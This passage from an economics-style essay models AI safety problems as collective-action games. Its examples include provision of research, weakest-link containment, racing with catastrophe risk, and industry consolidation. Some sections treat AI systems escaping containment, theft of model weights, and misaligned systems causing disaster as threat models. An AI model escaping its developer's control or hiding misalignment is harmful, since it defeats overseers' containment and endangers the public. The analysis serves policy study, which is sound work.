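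Whether careful AI development earns more depends on who bears the losses from accidents. In Tsoy's model, a provider supplies a language model to competing firms, and the firms bear the losses. In the paper's example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty. More safety training makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can add its own training before competing for customers.

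Competition can increase safety when a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and so sells more, partly by taking business from its rivals. Suppose there are three firms whose products are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0, unrelated, to 1, identical). By Tsoy's formulas, for every 2.5 that a firm gains by reducing accidents, each rival loses 0.5, so the industry gains only 1.5. Each firm considers only its own gain, so if doubling the amount of safety data halves the cost of accidents, each will use about 29% more data than would maximise the industry's profits.

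Firms can invest more in safety than is best for the industry but still less than is best for everyone. If consumers' gains from cheaper products also count, the firms in this example use about 9% less safety data than they should, and that comparison leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. Fiercer competition can also reduce profits so much that the firms spend less on safety.

The provider has weaker incentives. Suppose a round of safety training costs it 20 and is worth 10 to each of the three firms. If the provider can capture half of that value through its fees, it would earn only 15, so it does not do the training. The firms would gain by together paying it more, but each negotiates its own fee separately, after the provider has decided how much to train. Tsoy finds only that the provider may spend too little, because some of the value it shares in comes from clients taking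 business from one another, which does not benefit the industry as a whole.

The frontier developer in this model is the provider, so the encouraging result applies mainly to its clients. Competition between developers might not help. Tsoy sketches a market with several providers and finds that safety spending stays the same and fees are lower, as long as clients cannot easily switch between them. Making the provider share its clients' existing liability changes only the fee, since the provider passes the cost on to them.

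### Harm to people who are not customers

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that passengers cannot judge the safety of aviation software, and that complex AI systems are just as hard to assess. A developer that improves its safety record in ways customers cannot see has no reason to expect a higher price. Independent testing could help customers recognise these improvements.

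Self-interest would not make customers pay to protect strangers. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents expected harm of 4 to the customer and 20 to other people. It is worth 24, but a customer who cares only about their own safety will pay at most 4. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* gives the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Drivers have their own reasons to want good brakes, so a market for safe cars also protects some pedestrians.

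AI often lacks this overlap. Someone who buys facial recognition to track political opponents gains nothing from safeguards against that use, and may choose a supplier without them. A developer might want to build the safeguards anyway, but if it is not liable for the harm, it may never recover their cost. Microsoft has asked for regulation of facial recognition that would require companies to invest in reducing such risks.

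Catastrophic risk, which Tsoy's model excludes, also weakens customers' incentive to pay for safety. A hospital that buys a more expensive AI model from a careful developer bears the whole extra cost, while any reduction in the risk of a global disaster benefits everyone. Each customer is therefore in a provision game with all the others and is tempted to buy the cheaper model. A developer may still be careful about such disasters because they endanger it too. But neither customer demand nor danger to itself gives a developer much reason to prevent fraud or harassment that hurts strangers but satisfies the paying user and leaves the company in business.

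## Which game fits which safety problem

The provision view works best for research that anyone can copy, and the commons view works best for the danger of developers moving too fast. AI safety covers several problems, which differ in who benefits from a precaution, how developers' efforts combine, and what kind of remedy would help. Much of the disagreement between the two views comes from treating these as a single problem.

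In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model match entries from a catalogue of AI risks to six standard two-player games. The model classified 604 of the 1,612 entries as involving several parties reacting to one another, and it matched each of these to three games on average. Its instructions encouraged multiple matches, so the average reflects the method as much as the risks. Cobben and colleagues' own short list is more useful. They link capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt (the assurance game), and the setting of standards to coordination games, in which players mainly need to match each other's choices.

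### How individual efforts combine

In the basic provision game, only total spending matters. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) points out that individual efforts can also combine in other ways. Under total effort, the shared result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, under weakest link on the lowest effort, and under best shot on the highest. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) illustrates the three rules with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of all its builders, or on the height of its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one may matter.

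Varian works out who pays under each rule when players value the result differently. The earlier provision game can show this with a small change. Suppose developers A, B and C each have a payoff of

v ln F − s,

where s is the developer's own spending, F is the combined result, and v is 10 for A, 8 for B and 6 for C.

Under total effort, one more unit of spending costs a developer 1 and gives it a benefit of v/F, where F is total spending. A therefore wants F to reach 10, while B wants 8 and C wants 6. In equilibrium A spends 10 and the others spend nothing, because A would top up any smaller total, and B and C have no reason to add to 10. At the joint optimum, the combined benefit to all three developers of one more unit equals its cost, so 24/F = 1 and F = 24.

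Under weakest link, a developer that spends more than the lowest spender wastes the difference. All three spending 6 is an equilibrium, but so is all three spending 2, because no developer can raise the lowest level alone. No level above 6 is an equilibrium, because C wants only 6. For the group, raising everyone's spending by one unit costs 3 and brings a benefit of 24/F, so the best level is 8 each.

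Under best shot, exactly one developer pays. It could be A, spending 10, or C, spending 6. C could be the one who pays because A can't add 4 to C's work and would have to spend the full 10 itself to get a better result. Varian expects the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost to pay under both total effort and best shot, but under best shot that is only one of the possible outcomes.

| Rule | Result in equilibrium | Who pays | Joint optimum |
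|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 10 | A alone | 24 |
| Weakest link | Any level up to 6 | All three, equally | 8 |
| Best shot | 10, 8 or 6 | One developer alone | 24 |

Hirshleifer found that, compared with total effort, weakest link tends to reduce the shortage of a public good and best shot makes it worse. In this example, developers can reach 75% of the best level under weakest link and 42% under total effort, but may reach only 25% under best shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) also found, in experiments, the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. But under weakest link, developers that expect little of one another can get stuck at a very low level.

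Varian also considers players who choose one after another. Under weakest link, this solves the problem of low expectations. If A openly spends 6, B and C do best by matching it. Under total effort, choosing in sequence can lower the total. If A can commit to spending nothing before the others choose, B will pay for 8 units itself. The total then falls from 10 to 8, while A's payoff rises from 13.0 to 20.8. A developer that announces its safety budget early may therefore encourage its rivals to match it or leave them to pay for safety, depending on how their efforts combine.

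### When a careless rival makes caution less worthwhile

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies precautions that protect whoever takes them from only part of a danger. In its main example, two airlines decide whether to screen their own passengers' checked bags. Neither has time to screen bags transferred from the other, so an airline that screens can still receive a bomb from one that doesn't.

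Suppose an airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own bags. If its partner does not screen, there is also a 10% chance that a bomb will arrive from the partner. Screening costs 185. The expected cost to an airline is then:

| | Partner screens | Partner does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| Airline does not screen | 200 | 280 |

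If its partner screens, an airline that screens too prevents an expected loss of 200 and ends up 15 better off. If its partner doesn't screen, a bomb from the partner would destroy the plane anyway in 10% of cases, so screening prevents an expected loss of only 180 and leaves the airline 5 worse off.

The cost of screening determines which game the airlines are in. Below 180, each airline screens whatever the other does. Between 180 and 200 they are in an assurance game, and between 200 and 280 they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring each airline that the other will screen is enough in the assurance game but fails in the prisoner's dilemma, which with these numbers covers a much wider range of costs.

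Kunreuther and Heal contrast the bomb with a computer virus. A bomb can destroy only one plane, but a virus that enters a network through one machine can damage all the others, which makes it a public bad. An AI system that escaped from one developer and could harm all of them would be more like the virus. If a developer's own risk is p and the loss is L, removing that risk is worth

p × L × (the chance that nobody else causes the loss).

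Rivals' carelessness reduces the last factor. It did not reduce a developer's preferred speed in the earlier derivation of the hazard externality. The results differ because a developer pays for protection whether or not a disaster follows.

The same formula explains how one party can tip the rest into being careful. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give an example with three computers on a network. One has a 50% chance of catching a virus and spreading it to the others, and the other two have a 10% chance each. An infection costs every owner 1,000, and protection costs each of the two safer owners 85. If nobody has protection, it is worth only

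10% × 1,000 × 90% × 50% = 45

to a safer owner, so neither buys it. Once the riskiest owner has bought it, its value to each of them rises to 90, and both follow. If protection cost one of them 95, that owner would still wait, but only until the other safer owner had bought it. The value would then be 100.

In this network game, the smallest group that can tip everyone else consists of the members that create the most danger for others. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) adds that starting with this group is also the cheapest way to move everyone to the better equilibrium. That could be somewhat encouraging for a regulator with a small staff. However, the developer that creates the most danger may also be the hardest to persuade, especially if it is dangerous because it cares less about safety than the others do.

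### Three developers and an escape

Containment means keeping an AI system inside the environment where its developer intends it to run. Suppose each of three developers has a 1% risk of a harmful escape. If the risks are independent, the chance of no harmful escape is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.0%. The table shows how this chance changes if one developer is careless, and if a careful developer then eliminates its own risk.

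| Risk at each developer | Chance of no escape, independent causes | Chance of no escape, shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1% | 97.0% | 99% |
| 1%, 1%, 10% | 88.2% | 90% |
| 0%, 1%, 10% | 89.1% | 90% |

If the causes are independent, perfect containment at a careful developer adds only 0.9 percentage points. The careless developer could add 8.8 points just by copying what its rivals already do.

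The careful developers' effort still helps a little, so this isn't strictly a weakest-link problem. When the developers' risks are small and independent, the total risk is close to their sum, which resembles a total-effort game. But in a total-effort game, one developer can make up for another's lack of effort by spending more. Here it can't fully do so, because it can't reduce its own risk below zero. If one of three developers has a 10% chance of an escape, the other two can't raise the overall chance of no escape above 90%, however much they spend.

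The risks may not be independent either. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) cites a concern that AI agents built partly from the same components could have the same vulnerabilities. The last column of the table assumes the extreme case, in which anything that defeats a careful developer's containment also defeats the careless developer's. The chance of an escape somewhere is then the careless developer's 10%, and further effort by a careful developer does not reduce it. This is exactly the weakest-link game, and containment gets closer to it the more developers' failures have a common cause.

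A careless developer does little to discourage the others from investing in safety unless its own risk is large. If both rivals are at 1%, a developer that removes its own 1% risk lowers the overall risk by 0.98 points. If one rival is at 10%, the reduction is 0.89 points, about 9% less. Tipping would therefore work only if the cost of protection fell in the narrow range between the values of those two reductions. A rival with a 50% risk would halve the value of protection, so tipping would matter much more. At the lower risks, the main reason to work on the careless developer is the danger it creates itself.

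Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is closer to a weakest-link game because thieves choose their targets. A thief who would accept any frontier model will try the developer with the worst security. Heal and Kunreuther describe a similar choice in the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. The bomb entered the airline system in Malta, presumably because the bombers thought security there was weaker than Pan Am's in London.

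If a developer improves its security, a thief may move on to a rival. Every developer therefore has a private reason to avoid being the easiest target, and Heal and Kunreuther expect more firms to protect themselves when attackers respond this way. But more security at the best-guarded developer doesn't stop a thief who was already going elsewhere. Even strong security may not deter an attacker. In a version of Varian's model with one attacker and one defender, if the attacker has more to gain relative to the cost of its effort than the defender does, the defender has to make its maximum effort and still faces attacks. A company guarding its weights against a foreign intelligence service could be in that position.

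### Six safety problems compared

| Safety problem | Closest game | Reason | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | Provision, under best shot or total effort | All developers can use a result that one of them paid for | Using the result may cost each developer more than it gains |
| Containment and protection of weights | Close to weakest link | Careful developers cannot make up for a careless one | If failures are independent, each developer's care still counts |
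| Speed of capability work | Shared hazard combined with a contest | Going faster endangers everyone and improves the developer's odds of winning | Developers that see little danger may hurry without any contest |
| Evaluation standards | Coordination | Results are easier to compare if developers use the same tests | Developers may agree on a test that is too easy |
| Incident reports | Provision, sometimes through a members-only club | A warning helps every developer with the same weakness | Embarrassment and lawsuits may deter reporting more than free riding does |
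| Public tolerance | Divided resource | An accident at one developer leaves less tolerance for the rest | Regulators may learn to tell careful developers from careless ones |

If one reliable method for detecting deceptive models would be enough for everyone, published research is a best-shot problem, and developers may all wait for someone else to find the method. If progress comes from hundreds of partial results, it is a total-effort problem. Heal and Kunreuther treat research as the reverse of network security, where one party's effort makes effort more worthwhile for the others. A firm has less reason to work on a research problem that somebody else will probably solve, unless being first brings an advantage such as a patent. A successful safety team at one developer could therefore lead its rivals to cut theirs.

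Evaluation standards involve less conflict than the other problems. De Neufville and Baum find that collective action is easier when individual and collective interests converge than when they diverge. Suppose two developers use different safety tests. Comparable results would be worth 10 to each of them, and switching tests costs 3. Each would prefer the other to switch, but either would gain 7 by switching alone. Once they use the same test, neither has a reason to leave it, even if every dangerous model passes it, so coordination doesn't ensure that the common standard protects the public.

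The conflict also returns when a lot depends on the test results. If a government required models to pass a test before release, each developer would favour the test on which its own model did best, and the choice of standard would become part of the contest for the lead. Someone also has to pay to write the test, which is a provision problem.

A club can reduce free riding on incident reports by letting only those who report read what others have reported. But a developer outside the club may then repeat an accident that the members could have warned it about. If the accident would harm the members too, excluding that developer puts them at risk as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI among its priorities. It argues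 that much of what safety researchers learn can help every party with little or no loss of competitive advantage. That seems more likely to be true of a technical description of a fault than of the name of the company that had it.

The classification of public tolerance is the least certain in the table. Public tolerance counts as a divided resource only while outsiders judge developers as a group. Better inspections could let a government halt one company's work without restricting the others, and each developer's reputation would then depend mostly on its own conduct.

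### How a problem changes type

A problem can move from one row to another even if the technology's danger stays the same. Suppose a developer publishes a method for monitoring AI agents. The research was a best-shot provision problem, which that developer has now solved. But using the method slows products down, which lowers the payoff of each developer that adopts it by 6. Each adoption also reduces the expected harm to each of the three developers by 4.

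Each adoption of the method costs the developer 6 and is worth 12 to the group, but the developer gets back only 4, so nobody adopts it. Publication has ended the shortage of knowledge, but the developers still share a hazard because none of them uses the method. Funding more research of the same kind would not help, though research that lowered the cost of using the method might. If the cost fell to 3, every developer would adopt it for its own benefit.

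The result is different if the method works only when all three developers use it, perhaps because their agents constantly deal with one another. If it is then worth 10 to each developer, each will pay the 6 as long as it expects the others to. This makes adoption both a weakest-link problem and an assurance game. A credible announcement could be enough to start adoption, whereas in the shared-hazard version each developer would still gain by not adopting.

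According to the Singapore Consensus, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. It considers the science comparatively mature for sexual abuse material and fake nude images of real people, where the main constraints are standardisation, adoption and how easily people can remove safeguards from models. If that is right, more research funding would have done little to prevent those incidents, though research as a whole may still be underfunded.

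Protecting weights also changes from a weakest-link problem to a provision problem when someone openly releases a comparable model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks. Where that gap holds, guarding the weights of today's best model delays the spread of its capabilities by months. The delay may still be valuable, since a release cannot be undone and users can remove a model's safeguards fairly easily. Society can use the time to prepare, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. Those repairs protect people no matter who pays for them, which makes funding them a provision problem.

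### Three tests for a new problem

The first question in choosing a game is who can be excluded from the benefit. If a developer can exclude non-payers, it can sell access or form a club, and free riding becomes less of an obstacle. Exclusion may be possible for a tool but not for its effects. A company can charge for software that detects attacks, but it cannot charge everyone who is safer because a hospital bought it.

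The next step is to work out how developers' efforts combine. Suppose the most careful developer doubled its effort and the least careful did nothing. If the shared result would improve a lot, the problem is closer to total effort or best shot. If it would barely change, the problem is closer to weakest link, and the least careful developer deserves most of the attention.

Finally, the choice of game depends on whether safety requires paying for an act or limiting one. Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, which AI Impacts applied to AI, sorts global public goods into five types. Besides best shot, weakest link and total effort, he includes mutual restraint, in which countries refrain from doing something, and coordination, in which they all do the same thing. Barrett argues that mutual restraint needs no financing but is hard to enforce, while best shot normally has no enforcement problem,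 although countries may have to share the cost. Slowing down AI development would therefore call for an enforceable agreement rather than a fund, whereas discovering a new safety method may call for shared funding.

Weakest-link problems don't fit neatly into this last test, because they require everyone to reach a minimum. That may mean paying for a laggard's security or forbidding the laggard to operate until its security improves. Varian shows that making a party pay for every failure is generally not enough to produce the best level of effort in weakest-link problems. A rule that makes parties pay only if they fell below a set standard of care can do so, partly because each party then knows what to expect of the others.

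Different parts of one project may fit different games. The Singapore Consensus recommends shared filters that would keep information about biological and chemical weapons out of training data. Building such a filter is a best-shot problem because one good filter could serve every developer, so a grant to a single team might be enough. Using it is closer to a weakest-link problem, because someone who wants help with a weapon can choose a model trained without it. A grant would not fix that if unfiltered data made models more useful to paying customers. The remedy is a rule against training without the filter, and it has to cover the developer least willing to use it.

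## How the number of developers changes the outcome

Olson argued that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing the best amount of a public good, because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own contribution. If that holds for AI developers, the industry could become safer when two of them merge and more dangerous when a new one enters.

### From three developers to six

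A first test is to double the number of developers in the three small games from three to six. In the provision game, each developer's payoff is 10 ln S − s, so each still wants total spending to reach 10, and the total stays there. The joint optimum rises from 30 to 60, because each unit of research now benefits six developers. Spending falls from a third of the optimum to a sixth, so Olson is right that the shortfall grows. But the amount of research is unchanged, and if the developers split the cost equally, each one's payoff rises from 19.7 to 21.4.

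In the shared hazard game, doubling the number of developers from three to six leaves total speed at 6, with each developer going half as fast. The jointly optimal total speed falls from 2 to 1, because the same hazard now endangers six businesses instead of three. Each developer's payoff drops from −6 to −12, because it bears the same harm as before but earns half as much from its own speed.

The divided resource is the only case in which total use rises with more developers. Each developer stops adding use when 12 − Y − y = 0. With six developers instead of three, each takes 12/7, and total use rises from 9 to about 10.3, while the optimum stays at 6. The group's total payoff falls from 27 to 17.6, out of a possible 36. With a very large number of developers, total use would approach 12, where a unit is worth nothing, as in Gordon's fishery.

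These results depend on the provision game's assumption that a newcomer benefits from safety research as much as the existing developers do, without reducing their benefit. If six developers instead share the market that three had, each benefits half as much, and its payoff becomes 5 ln S − s. Total spending then falls to 5, while the optimum stays at 30.

| Game | Assumption | Total with three | Total with six | Joint optimum |
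|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Each newcomer adds its own benefit | 10 | 10 | 30, then 60 |
| Provision | Developers share a fixed benefit | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Provision from a budget | Each newcomer brings a budget of 40 | 30 | 34.3 | 60, then 120 |
| Provision from a budget | Developers share a budget of 120 | 30 | 17.1 | 60 |
| Shared hazard | Each newcomer adds its own stake | 6 | 6 | 2, then 1 |
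| Shared hazard | Developers share a fixed stake | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Divided resource | The resource stays the same | 9 | 10.3 | 6 |
| Divided resource | The resource doubles | 9 | 20.6 | 6, then 12 |

*The two budget rows use the game in which a developer's payoff is what it keeps multiplied by total research.*

Extra developers do more damage when they share something fixed. With a fixed stake, each of six developers has half as much to lose in a disaster as each of three, so together they go twice as fast. Even if the resource doubles along with the number of developers, as in the last row, overuse rises from 50% to 71%, because each developer now ignores a larger part of the crowding it causes.

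The right assumption for AI depends on the input. A new company that raises money from new investors adds to the industry's budget, but if it hires safety researchers from its rivals, it draws on a pool that grows slowly.

### Adding a competitor to the race

The race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives each developer the same computing power regardless of how many developers there are. Its main version also assumes that, at a given research share, the industry as a whole is as dangerous with two developers as with five. Adding a developer therefore doesn't increase the danger by itself, which isolates the newcomer's effect on how the others behave.

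Developers in the model stop slowing down when the value of a month of delay equals Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Both terms rise with the number of developers, N, because a developer in a larger industry takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. The prize's share of the industry's value, π, falls as more developers join, but more slowly than N − 1 rises. For example, going from two developers to three lowers π from 0.6 to 0.5 but doubles N − 1.

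| Developers | Safety required from a month of delay | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe, industry's danger fixed | Chance of catastrophe, each developer's danger fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 56% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 83% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 87% |

*The second and third columns belong to the version in which the industry's danger is fixed. The first row and the last column come from applying the paper's formulas and interpolating between its results.*

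Adding a second developer makes by far the biggest difference. A lone developer has nobody to race and bears all of the hazard counted in the model, so it behaves as the three would under a common rule. With four or more developers, research takes 95% of computing power, the most the model allows because safety always gets 5%. That would leave nothing for customers, so the last two rows are better read as a limit than as a forecast. Still, the results suggest that a merger from five developers to four might lower the risk very little, while one from three to two could lower it by about 20 points.

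If the danger each developer poses is fixed instead, every newcomer adds another source of accidents. Each developer then takes the same amount of its own hazard into account, however many others there are. Beyond three developers the contest weakens, because the prize is a smaller part of what each has to lose. Five developers require 7.5% from a month of delay, the same as two do, and each puts a little over a third of its computing power into research. The risk is still higher with five, because two and a half times as many developers could cause a catastrophe.

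The number of rivals also changes how they respond when one developer holds back a little. Its restraint improves their odds of winning the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but it can also increase what they gain from a further head start. In the model, where N is the number of developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times an ordinary business, and speed up if it is worth less. With the paper's prize of three times an ordinary business, a single rival would slow down, two rivals would not react, and three or more would speed up if they could still go faster. Asking one developer to lead by example is therefore more promising in a small industry.

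### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's odds of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to "doom". When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to doom once somebody builds it.

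They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving it. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar "suicide region", in which competitive pressure forces firms to deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss.

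Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the conditional risk on one side of the critical size and raise it on the other. A simpler race with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Each developer puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. The first to finish wins 100 if its AI is safe. If its AI causes a disaster, every developer loses 100. The chance of a disaster equals the winner's speed share, so a winner that put 25% into speed has a 25% chance of causing one. Finishing is therefore worth

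100(1 − x) − 100x = 100 − 200x.

The chance of finishing soon is proportional to x, so speed brings in x(100 − 200x), and a little more speed adds 100 − 400x. But finishing also ends the race, and the developer gives up whatever it expected from letting the race continue. Call that U. Its best choice satisfies

100 − 400x = U.

A developer is less careful when it expects to do badly from the race (a low U). More rivals lower U, because any of them might win or cause a disaster, so each developer takes less care.

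| Developers | Risk | Expected payoff | Risk with ten times the resources | Expected payoff with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 5 | 21% | 15 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 6 | 27% | −9 | 29% | −16 |

*Developers discount the future at 10% a year. With the original resources, a developer that put everything into speed would take ten years on average if it had no rivals.*

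Extra resources end the race sooner, so the race's expected result counts for more today. With two developers, that result is good, so U rises and each developer shifts resources towards safety. With six, it is bad, so U falls and each developer tries harder to finish first. None of the six would gain by dropping out, because a developer that stopped while the five better-funded rivals continued would expect to lose 27 instead of 16.

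The critical number of developers in this example is three. In general, it is two plus the prize divided by the loss from a disaster, so if the prize were five times the loss, it would be seven. Developers that disagree about the size of the prize or the loss will disagree about whether the industry has passed the critical number.

Dziuda concludes that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. In the example, merging six developers into two with the same total resources would lower the risk from 27% to 23%, while giving all six more money would raise it.

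In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, a new entrant can improve welfare in some environments if it is a cautious public project. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and also lead private competitors to be more careful. The second effect depends on rivals becoming more careful when another developer does, which in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* happens only when there are few rivals or the prize is large.

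### More teams and what they know

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the developer with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the effect of adding developers depends on what they know about one another. The table applies the model's formulas to developers with full enmity. A higher μ means that capability matters more relative to skipping precautions.

| What each developer knows | Two developers, μ = 2 | Five developers, μ = 2 | Two developers, μ = 10 | Five developers, μ = 10 |
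|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

When everyone knows every capability, extra developers raise the risk because the second is then likely to be closer behind the leader.

In the middle row, where each developer knows only its own capability, there is an exception: extra developers make the race safer when capability matters a great deal. A developer in this position takes risks only if its capability is low. The winner will almost always be a strong developer, and with five competitors it is even less likely that all of them are weak. Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend breaking up developers to get this benefit, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capability. They recommend encouraging groups to merge.

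LaCroix and Mohseni also favour small numbers, but for a different reason, and they mean small groups within a larger population. In their model of ethics guidelines, a researcher's cooperation is more likely to decide whether a group succeeds when the group is small. If half the population cooperates and a group needs half its members to cooperate, one researcher's choice has a 50% chance of being decisive in a group of two, 25% in a group of ten and 18% in a group of twenty. They suggest aiming agreements at individual laboratories or professional organisations before attempting a universal set of principles.

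That advice is about how to divide up an agreement, and it doesn't imply that there should be fewer companies. If one laboratory's failure could harm everybody, then the failure of one small agreement could too, even if a hundred others had succeeded.

### Group size in the laboratory

Economists have tested Olson's claim in experiments where people play for money or other rewards. The usual experiment works like the Provision game of Gächter and colleagues. A player who keeps a token gets 1 cent. A token put in the group account pays every member a fixed amount, such as 0.30 cents (the individual return). If the individual return is below 1 cent, a selfish player contributes nothing, regardless of group size.

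Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10 to separate the effect of group size from the effect of each member's return from the public good. Larger groups did worse at providing the good when the return fell as the group grew, but no worse than small groups when the return was the same.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested groups of up to 100 people. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, who received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. With a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more on average than groups of 4 and 10. With a return of 0.75, group size made no discernible difference.

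Most of these students played for extra course credit, over several weeks, and might have taken the game less seriously than if they had played for money. But three groups of 40 that played for cash contributed even more. The researchers also counted anyone who missed a round as contributing nothing, and in the later rounds 35% to 45% of members in the groups of 100 were absent. This would tend to make large groups look less cooperative. Free riding was still common. By the last round, more than a third of the members in two groups of 100 gave nothing, though another 15% to 20% gave everything.

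The likely explanation is that the large groups had much more to gain. At a return of 0.30, full cooperation turns each member's 50 tokens into the equivalent of 60 in a group of four and 1,500 in a group of 100. Full contributors also need to number at least four to do better than if nobody had contributed, which requires everyone in a group of four but only any four members of a group of 100. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return for groups of 40 to 0.03, so that full cooperation again turned 50 tokens into only 60, contributions fell.

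An online experiment in *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) similarly found that, with a return of 0.5, people in groups of 40 contributed more than people in groups of four. The paper also tested a many-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player's benefit from full cooperation is the same for any group size, and found that larger groups cooperated less. Later laboratory experiments with more than 5,000 people, in groups of up to 100, found that large groups with small returns could provide a public good as effectively as small groups with large returns.

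With real public goods, the first contributions often help a lot and later ones add little. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015) suggests that groups of intermediate size may cooperate most in such cases. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) reach a similar conclusion with a theoretical model of groups that interact repeatedly and whose members are sometimes unable to contribute. In it, adding members encourages cooperation in relatively small groups and discourages it in relatively large ones.

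So the experiments only partly support Olson. They fit the same pattern as the small games, in which extra members do the most harm when they share a fixed benefit and may do none when each adds to the total benefit. A safety method that protects every developer's separate business is closer to the second case. The experiments are much weaker evidence about racing, because no student in them could win a market by contributing less than the others.

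### The case for consolidation and its costs

The race models support consolidation. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, risk is 22 percentage points lower with two developers than with three. That comparison removes the third developer's computing power, which the survivors would get in a merger. By the paper's formulas, this would not change the result, because two developers with 50% more computing power each would keep the same pace by using about 7% of it for research instead of 11%.

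A common rule for all three developers lowers the risk by 69 points without closing or merging any of them. Consolidation is the second-best option in this model, and its main advantage is that a regulator would not have to monitor research shares afterwards. Even a lone developer would still ignore what the public stands to lose.

The race models leave out the danger of concentrated power. They count catastrophes, so a company that kept control of an extremely powerful AI and used it to dominate everyone else would count as a success. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a future with a single dominant AI, a "singleton", as "determined almost entirely by the initial values" that its builders gave it. If there were several developers, the others might at least limit what one of them could do. Expecting a single winner may also make the race more dangerous, because developers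 have more reason to cut safety if second place is worth nothing. An expected merger might therefore start a race to lead the merged company.

Fewer developers also means fewer independent attempts at safety. *The Polarity Problem* considers advanced AI systems that each have a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. With ten independent systems, there is a 65% chance that at least one is aligned, but only a one in ten billion chance that all ten are. More attempts help if one aligned system can protect people from the rest, which makes this a best-shot problem. If a single misaligned system is enough to cause a disaster, it is a weakest-link problem, and every extra attempt makes things worse.

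The case for several attempts is stronger in safety research, since a failed idea in a laboratory rarely hurts anyone. If each developer has an independent 30% chance of finding a good monitoring method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88% with six developers and 51% with two. A merged company could keep all six teams, but a single management might well have them all pursue the same approach.

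Some shared safety work also benefits from having more developers involved. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, argues that joint investments in safety become more valuable as participation grows, which could make cooperation the best choice for everyone. For example, suppose joining an incident-reporting club lowers a developer's payoff by 6, and each report from another member raises it by 2. If every member files one report, a developer who joins a club of three gains 4 from the others' reports, for a net loss of 2, while one who joins a club of six gains 10, for a net gain of 4.

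Foreign rivals limit how much a country can reduce risk by merging its developers. Suppose three American developers and one equally capable foreign developer were racing as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Merging the three Americans would leave two competitors and reduce the risk from 81% to 53%. That is a large reduction, but the risk would still be far above the 6% expected with a lone developer and no foreign rival.

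The merger could also turn a race between companies into one between governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would leave less time to work on alignment and make it harder for them to cooperate on safety research. Officials who could not accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, national champions may have more enmity than ordinary companies. With μ = 2 and every capability known, going from five developers to two lowers the risk from 45% to 23% if enmity stays at 0.5, but only to 42% if enmity rises to 1 because the remaining two represent rival governments.

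## What subsidies do in each game

Merging developers or adding new ones changes who plays. Governments and donors can also use money to change what the existing players choose, and they have four main ways to do it:

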